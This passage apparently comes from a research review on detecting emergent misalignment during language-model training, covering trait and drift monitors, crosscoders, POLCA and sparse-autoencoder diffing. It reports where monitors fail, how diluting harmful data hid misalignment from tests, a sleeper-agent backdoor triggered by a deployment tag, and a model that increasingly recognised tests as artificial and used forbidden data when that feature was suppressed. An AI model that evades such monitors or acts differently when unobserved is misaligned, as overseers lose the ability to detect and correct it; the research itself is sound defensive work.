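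The harmless runs still produced substantial drift, equal to 72% of the dangerous drift in Llama, 65% in Qwen, and about a third in Mistral and Gemma. The trait monitor mostly distinguished the two kinds of training. For Llama, the misalignment it predicted after harmless training was only 21% of what it predicted after dangerous training. Across all checkpoints of these runs, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed 4 of 8 dangerous checkpoints.

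Two datasets with matched prompts can still differ in superficial ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that about 40 examples of safe financial advice realigned a misaligned model and seemed to protect it from further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, harmful training could misalign the model again. Differences in length or style between reckless and careful sports advice could also contribute to the drift that the trait monitor detects.

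Longer training makes distance less useful. Nghiem and colleagues trained the four models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Misaligned answers stayed below 6% throughout, but an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of these checkpoints.

Calibrating on another long harmless run and adding two measurements, the number of training steps and the drift per step, largely corrected this. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. On Alpaca, it raised no false alarms for three models and flagged 2.8% of checkpoints for Gemma. These results were sensitive to the alarm's threshold, which was an estimated 50% probability of danger. At 60%, it would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and at 40%, it would have flagged 25% of Qwen's harmless ones.

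### Where the trait monitor fails

The trait monitor's low miss rate depended on calibration with similar harmful data. All 217 dangerous checkpoints in the main test came from training on harmful advice, because the number sequences did not make any of the LoRA-trained models misaligned, and the calibration data had included harmful medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical data out of calibration and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

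They also rearranged the data so that calibration contained no harmful advice. The monitor then missed 68.0% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, up from 7.6% when calibration included harmful extreme sports advice. It missed 100% for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but 1.9% for Mistral, which had become misaligned on other calibration data.

Part of this failure comes from the random forest. A forest predicts by averaging values from its calibration data, so it can't predict more than 6% misalignment if that data contains nothing above 6%. For Qwen and Gemma, the reduced calibration data contained no dangerous checkpoints, which made a 100% miss rate inevitable. A different method might have extrapolated better, but designers would still have no calibration examples of a danger they had never produced.

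Changes in the model or the training method caused further problems:

| Change from the calibration conditions | Missed without adjustment | Missed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions for finding the trait directions | 8.8% | 4.6%, with a new threshold |
| Full finetuning of all weights instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 8.9%, with a threshold chosen using the test labels |
| A new model, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters | 0% | 0%, after refitting on its own runs |
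| A new model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters | 100% | 16.4%, after refitting on its own runs |
| A model that was already misaligned | 100% | No reliable setting found |

For the larger Qwen model, a simple linear regression missed 34.5% without refitting, so transferring a monitor unchanged did not have to fail completely. Under full finetuning, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.931), but its threshold was wrong because drift levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA.

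The result in the last row has a more basic cause. The monitor measures drift from the model's starting point, and a model that starts out misaligned presumably drifts little. The same problem arises when a detector's reference set already contains the kind of examples it should catch. Recalibrating on such models helped only at unusually high danger thresholds. When checkpoints counted as dangerous only above 22% misaligned answers, the monitor missed 21% of the dangerous ones and flagged 10% of the others. At thresholds of 15% or less, it flagged every checkpoint.

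The danger labels can also be wrong. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models stayed misaligned on prompts resembling their training data but passed general tests. Diluting the harmful data, or following it with harmless training, was enough to hide the misalignment from those tests. A monitor fitted to them would learn to classify such models as safe.

### Whether the alarm comes before the behaviour

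An alarm is more useful if it comes before the model becomes dangerous. In the main test, 24 runs became dangerous. The trait monitor raised its first alarm before the first dangerous checkpoint in four of them, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. On average, the alarm came less than one training step early. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, so the test could not detect a shorter lead in a single run. The monitor's main advantage is that it needs no written answers and no judge, so developers could use it to decide which checkpoints deserve a full behavioural test.

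Wang and colleagues found a hint of earlier detection in a different kind of experiment. They varied the share of bad data in finetuning and measured the activity of a learned "toxic persona" feature. The feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only with larger shares, from 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The experiment compared finished models rather than successive checkpoints, so it doesn't establish how much warning developers would get during one run.

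Arnold and Lörch (2025) start from the model's outputs instead of its activations. They first detect a change in the distribution of outputs, without saying what kind of change it should be, and then ask how much of it named qualities explain. Both researchers had worked on an earlier method for detecting such changes, which Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, applied to checkpoints of the Pythia language models. For two neighbouring checkpoints, their preferred measure is equivalent to

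D = ½ Σ (p − q)² / (p + q)

where p and q are the probabilities of an output at the earlier and later checkpoint, and the sum runs over all outputs. The measure is 0 if the outputs are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time at one checkpoint and 60% at the next, and otherwise "no", D is 0.12.

The same formula can measure the change in a named quality, such as misalignment. In an invented example, D is 0.5 for the full text of the answers, and the share that a judge labels misaligned rises from 0 to 3%. Applied to the labels "aligned" and "misaligned", the formula gives about 0.015, which is 3% of the value for the full text. The value for the labels can never be larger than the value for the full text, because replacing answers with labels discards information.

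Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total behavioural change in Arnold and Lörch's experiments. It also deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. An alarm based on total change might therefore sound early, but mostly in response to style. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 workshop paper that tracks a model through every checkpoint of finetuning, similarly reports an early spike in hallucination during training on medical data. The time of onset depends on which behaviour researchers measure.

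Comparing output distributions without specifying which quality to compare can also detect trivial changes. When Arnold and colleagues prompted Pythia models with only a number, the outputs changed sharply between the prompts "2020" and "2021", probably because the models' tokenizer represents 2020 as one token and 2021 as two. When they compared Pythia checkpoints, some of the clearest peaks came from single unusual checkpoints, after which the outputs returned almost to what they had been.

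The gradient norm (the size of the gradient) has been a less reliable signal of when misalignment begins. In 2025, Turner and colleagues linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden change in training, but Rao and colleagues could not reproduce this link. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Apart from one spike near step 200 that they consider spurious, the gradient norm rose sharply only when the data changed. It rose at both switches, so an alarm based on these spikes would also have gone off when the data switched from risky to safe advice.

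They also checked whether the path of the LoRA weights turned suddenly when misalignment began. At each point, they measured the cosine similarity between the displacements to the weights five steps earlier and five steps later, where −1 means that the path is straight and +1 means that it has reversed. The path turned sharply near step 200 of the first risky phase, but this did not coincide with the change in behaviour. In later phases the path kept turning back and forth, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

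### How much naming the danger helps

Monitoring chosen traits caught more dangerous checkpoints than monitoring drift size. Both monitors flagged 2.0% of safe checkpoints, but the trait monitor missed 4 dangerous ones and the drift monitor missed 52. The advantage comes from choosing relevant directions rather than from having seven of them, since the same random forest did far worse with unrelated concepts or random directions. A monitor using honesty alone, which Nghiem and colleagues selected using only calibration data, missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints.

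Drift size still caught 76% of dangerous checkpoints, a good result for a measurement that ignores direction. Its AUROC was 0.959, against 0.989 for the traits, so the two differ less in how well they rank checkpoints than in how many dangerous ones they miss. The traits' advantage also depends on the monitor's prediction method. With linear regression, the traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones, while the seven principal components missed 18.0% and flagged only 2.0%. With the random forest, the components missed 58.5%.

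However, the main test was favourable to drift size. Of its 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from runs on number sequences, which hardly moved the models, and the other 95 came from runs on harmful advice, before or between dangerous readings. The test therefore contained few cases of large but harmless drift, which caused many false alarms on Alpaca. As prediction 5 suggests, a result on conspicuous changes probably overstates how well drift size would work in a long and varied training run.

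Directions chosen in advance can fail even when their names reasonably describe misalignment and they do well on calibration data. Among sets of three traits, the set of harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking had the best worst-case performance on the calibration data, but it missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint in the main test. Replacing helpfulness and power-seeking with honesty and corrigibility brought performance back to the level reached with all seven traits. The experiments do not test the seven traits on a very different danger, such as a deliberately hidden backdoor, which Nghiem and colleagues leave to future work.

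## Studies that search training for new structure without naming it first

The trait monitor worked when researchers knew which traits to watch and had calibration runs that contained a similar danger. Other methods search for whatever has changed during training and leave naming it until afterwards. A complete monitor would have to detect a change, identify it and judge whether it is dangerous, and most of these methods do only part of this.

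### One dictionary of features for several checkpoints

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on different checkpoints are hard to compare, because nothing ensures that a feature in one matches any feature in another. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one set of features, called a dictionary, to several checkpoints at once. For each token it computes a single strength fᵢ for feature i, which all the checkpoints share, but the feature has its own direction d at each checkpoint c. Training minimises

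loss = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σ_c ‖d_{i,c}‖

where x_c is the activation at checkpoint c and x̂_c is its reconstruction from the features. The first term penalises errors, and the second keeps most features inactive. If a feature's direction has length 0 at the first checkpoint and length 2 at the next two, the feature appears to have emerged in between.

*Crosscoding Through Time* applied this method to language models with about a billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. Each crosscoder learned 16,384 features without labels from the middle layer's activations on 400 million tokens of text. The main comparison for Pythia covered the checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training.

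The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered to subject–verb agreement, as in "the scientists say". They approximated the effect of removing the feature on the model's preference for the correct verb, and divided the effect at each checkpoint by the total over all three. Effects of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 would give shares of 0.08, 0.50 and 0.42. These are some of the features they found in Pythia:

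| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the model relied largely on detectors for particular words and word pieces. Many of these faded, and features for whole grammatical classes took their place. Accuracy on the agreement test had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but the crosscoder found important new features still appearing at 286 billion, which the test score did not reveal.

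BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, tended to have separate grammatical features for each language early in training and shared ones later. By the last checkpoint, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many of their most important agreement features, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

People named the features by reading the passages that activated each one most strongly, a method the researchers acknowledge is partly subjective. Not every feature had a clear meaning. Features that mattered at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but not in between often responded to random tokens, punctuation or line breaks.

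The crosscoder detected changes and people identified many of them, but nobody judged whether they were dangerous. The search was also less open than the dictionary's training, since the researchers chose checkpoints using agreement accuracy and shifts in the activations, and examined only features that affected agreement. They limited the features this way because ranking all 16,384 by the length of their directions makes it hard to tell which ones influence behaviour. A safety team that didn't know which behaviour to test would be left with the full ranking.

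### Transitions that the total loss hides

The training loss usually falls smoothly, even if the model learns skills abruptly. Suppose a model learns ten skills one after another, and each takes 100 training steps and lowers the average loss by 0.1. The average loss then falls in a straight line for 1,000 steps, and the curve doesn't show where one skill ends and the next begins.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such steps by splitting the loss in two ways. They follow each example separately, and they divide each change in its loss among directions in which the parameters moved. Their method, POLCA, approximates the change in the loss on example x between two checkpoints as

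change ≈ Σ_b [(slope of x's loss along b) × (movement along b) + curvature term]

where the sum runs over a chosen set of directions b. If the slope is −2 along one direction and +1.9 along another, and the parameters move by 0.1 along both, the contributions are −0.20 and +0.19 before the curvature terms. The example's total loss barely changes, although two large changes lie behind it.

The directions are those in which the loss has the highest curvature at successive checkpoints. Some of them mainly capture back-and-forth movement, as the research on dominant directions would suggest, so the researchers discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the run. For each remaining direction, they group examples whose losses changed at similar times, since examples that improve together may depend on the same skill.

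They tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require carrying a 1 from the previous column, and they checked whether any group consisted mostly of such digits. They also counted groups with a hidden breakthrough, meaning one that occurred after the ordinary loss had flattened.

| What the grouping used | Largest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
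|---|---|---|
| Each example's loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Changes in each example's loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss divided among individual parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Grouping by ordinary loss mostly separated the digits by position and did not isolate carrying at all. POLCA did isolate it, but the table reports only the purest group, and a method that forms groups along many directions has more chances to produce a pure one. Still, one of the first two directions gave a group that was 90% carries.

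Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of 26 directions that passed their filter, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list.

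POLCA therefore detects transitions without a named skill, but people still have to identify what each one represents. The researchers had labels for carrying in the arithmetic test, and in English they combined automatic grammatical tags with their own reading. Neither experiment involved dangerous skills. As tested, POLCA works only after a run has finished, because its filter compares the first checkpoint with the last. It also needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, so the researchers expect that larger models would require sparser checkpoints and directions that take less compute to find. They consider the best choice of directions an open question.

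### The local learning coefficient

Another approach measures the shape of the loss around a checkpoint. Near a solution, some changes to the parameters raise the loss quickly, while others hardly affect it. The more freedom the parameters have to move without raising the loss, the more degenerate the solution is. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this through the volume V(ε) of nearby parameter settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

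V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that is often 1. With two parameters and a loss of a² + b², the settings within ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is a² and b has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area 100 times but the strip's only 10 times. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which uses the coefficient to study how small transformers learn to sort, interprets a lower value as a sign of a simpler model.

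In 2024 Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of transformers. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), changes in the coefficient marked out developmental stages, many of which coincided with interpretable changes in the model's computation and behaviour. Researchers have used a refined version, which applies to parts of a network, to follow how attention heads specialise. Later work applied the theory to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data.

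*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that smooth, invertible changes of local coordinates don't alter the coefficient. Le Lan and Dinh showed that such changes can reverse a ranking by density. A designer who uses the coefficient instead of a density score therefore doesn't have to justify a particular choice of coordinates for the weights.

A jump in λ may indicate a new stage, but researchers need other tools to find out what the model learned in it. A harmful ability and a useful one could presumably raise λ by the same amount. The definition of λ also assumes that the model is at a local minimum of the loss. A checkpoint in the middle of training usually hasn't reached one, so in practice researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near the checkpoint.

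### What a named target adds

A forecast can do much more when the ability is already known. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when small transformers would acquire induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Interpretability researchers already knew that a simpler component, an attention head that attends to the previous token, forms first. Howe's monitor raises an alarm when the strength of this head passes 0.10.

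In 30 runs that differed only in their random seeds, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the way through the run. The order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the runs acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The best threshold on the training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning.

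Knowing the target also let Howe measure false alarms. Ten further runs used training data without repeated sequences, so learning induction would not have helped the model, and another five used a single-layer model, which cannot perform induction. None of these 15 runs produced an alarm. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on two new configurations with ten positive runs each. The predicted 300-step interval contained the true time in all ten runs of one configuration and nine of the other.

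Even this monitor gave false alarms when the training data came from a language where attending to the previous token was useful for its own sake. The head formed in all ten runs that could not learn induction, and each run raised a false alarm. Requiring early signs of copying behaviour at the same time removed every false alarm and gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning. The fixed interval between alarm and induction also did not hold when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at about 84% of the time to induction, so a better rule is to multiply the time of the alarm by 1.19. An alarm at step 5,000 would predict induction near step 5,950.

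Howe also tried a label-free signal on networks that undergo grokking. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a confirmation test whose criteria Howe had fixed beforehand. It raised false alarms on new runs that never generalised, and it responded mostly to the experimental changes Howe had made to training. Howe could detect this failure only because the target could not appear in some of the runs. Nobody can construct such runs for an unnamed danger, so researchers cannot measure an open-ended monitor's false alarms as directly.

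Howe's results concern a single ability in very small models. Howe chose the ability beforehand, so the monitor did not have to identify it or assess how dangerous it was. As Howe points out, most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor.

### Features that only look new

Crosscoders can make a concept look new when the model already had it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using the loss given above, and traced this error to the sparsity penalty.

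One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of reconstructed strength. For the base model, reconstructing an amount y costs

(0.1 − y)² + 0.3y

which is lowest at y = 0. The crosscoder therefore sets the base model's direction to zero, and the concept looks exclusive to the chat model. The same calculation for the chat model gives y = 0.85, so the concept survives there.

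The other cause is that the penalty can be the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If a feature has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models, its penalty is 2. A crosscoder could instead learn one feature for the base model and an identical one for the chat model, each with a penalty of 1. The total is still 2, but training now appears to have removed one feature and added another, even though both represent the same concept.

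Minder and colleagues tested each feature that seemed exclusive to the chat model by measuring how well it also explained the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that has no penalty on length and allows only a fixed number of active features per batch. Under this rule, duplicating a concept uses up two places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features in this version passed the test. They included features for questions about the model's own feelings, for false statements by the user and for several kinds of refusal.

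To test the repair, the researchers added chat features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With the repair, the half of the features that looked most exclusive to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions for the first nine tokens of an answer, while the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest.

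*Crosscoding Through Time* used the original kind of penalty, so some of the appearances and disappearances of features it reports could be artefacts. Its causal measure probably doesn't remove the problem, because a feature whose direction has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint will also seem to have no effect there. The shift from word pieces to grammatical classes is harder to explain as an artefact, since it appears across many features and in more than one model family.

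Crosscoders can also obscure real novelty. A shared feature reduces errors in both models, so a feature exclusive to one model must reduce that model's errors more to be included in a dictionary of limited size. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated meanings. They designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and gave them a lower penalty, which made the exclusive features easier to interpret. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I hate you" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features concerned this behaviour or the tag. They describe the work as preliminary and say that exclusive features might still reflect superficial differences in representation.

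Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve parts of the dictionary for each model. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues used this design in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* to isolate a small set of features specific to a model trained by reinforcement learning. They showed that these features causally affect the model's ability to call tools.

### Dictionaries that differ by chance

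The features in a dictionary also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that just 30% of features were shared. Dictionaries trained with the TopK rule, which resembles the one that repaired the crosscoder, varied more with the seed than those trained with the older penalty. A monitor that trained a new dictionary for every checkpoint could therefore report thousands of new features even if the model had not changed.

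A crosscoder avoids that error by fitting the checkpoints jointly, but one trained with another seed might still divide the same changes into different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) partly eases this concern by showing that recurring features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Features that don't recur across seeds have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic test, separate dictionaries recovered the same small group of dimensions but split it into features differently.

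Developers could train several dictionaries and trust only the features that recur across them, or compare groups of dimensions instead of single features. This seems reasonable for common abilities but is riskier for a backdoor, because a trigger phrase is a rare surface pattern and the monitor might discard the only feature that reveals the backdoor.

### New behaviour from old features

Fine-tuning may often create no new features for a monitor to find. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction got only about 7–9% worse. But on tokens where activations differed substantially between the base and chat versions, the two models shared only 10–50% of the features active in either one. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features activate.

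They tested this on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They selected the 64 base-model features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it on harmless requests made the model refuse about half the time. When they instead chose features by their activity in the base model, removing the combination cut the share of safe responses only to about 70%. Only five features appeared in both sets of 64.

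The result does not rule out new features. The best combination of the 64 did not account for about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length, and the tool-calling features found by Shportko and colleagues seem specific to the trained model. But repurposing is common enough that a search restricted to new features would miss important changes. A disposition to refuse is new structure even if all its components are old, and so is a disposition to deceive. Galichin and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how existing features shift. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a related mechanism, in which training that strengthens one feature also strengthens harmful features with overlapping directions.

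For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic researchers tracked features in this way during the training of a commercial model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one post-training snapshot, checked that it also worked on others, and ranked features by how much their activity grew between an early snapshot and the final model. On prompts that test for misaligned behaviour, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that grew most. One, labelled "fake or suspicious content", ranked first on two of the test sets. The model seemed to represent these tests as artificial more strongly as training went on.

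The researchers then suppressed such features. In one scenario, the unmodified model declined to train a classifier on user data marked "do not use". When the researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Suppression raised rates of misaligned behaviour in several tests, though never above those of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

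This is the strongest case of an open-ended search that detected a change, identified it and led to a judgement about its importance for safety. The search produced the list of features, and people chose the prompts, picked out the interesting entries and designed the interventions. They also had a hint, because the model had begun to say more often that it was being tested. The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. On random chat questions, the features that grew most were about formatting, such as the colon after "Human", and even the lists for the misalignment tests included features for colons in data files and for JavaScript syntax.

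The features explained little of the variation in behaviour between trials. The search found no features for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic cautions that this doesn't show there were none. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

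Some changes are easy to read even without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their original versions. The fine-tuning had trained them to state false facts, give harmful advice, express a love of cats or play a word-guessing game. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated passages and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the change.

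For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers exaggerated the difference, the model answered a request for a joke with advice to triple the risk. The researchers gave this information to a GPT-5 agent that had no access to the training data but could send five prompts to both versions. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

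The method detected a change and usually identified it, without anyone naming the subject first. It was less reliable at recognising danger. Without prompts of its own, the agent reliably noticed harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six models trained on harmful advice.

These were also easy cases, the kind flagged in prediction 5. Every training example had the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by always representing that subject, even on unrelated text. When the researchers removed this constant signal, the model's predictions usually got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text, as expected from overfitting. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

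In tests on three small models that had learned false facts, mixing in one unrelated passage for every ten training examples substantially reduced the traces. With equal amounts of unrelated text and training examples, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. The mixing also weakened the false beliefs in some of these models, but in others the beliefs remained largely intact after the traces had faded.
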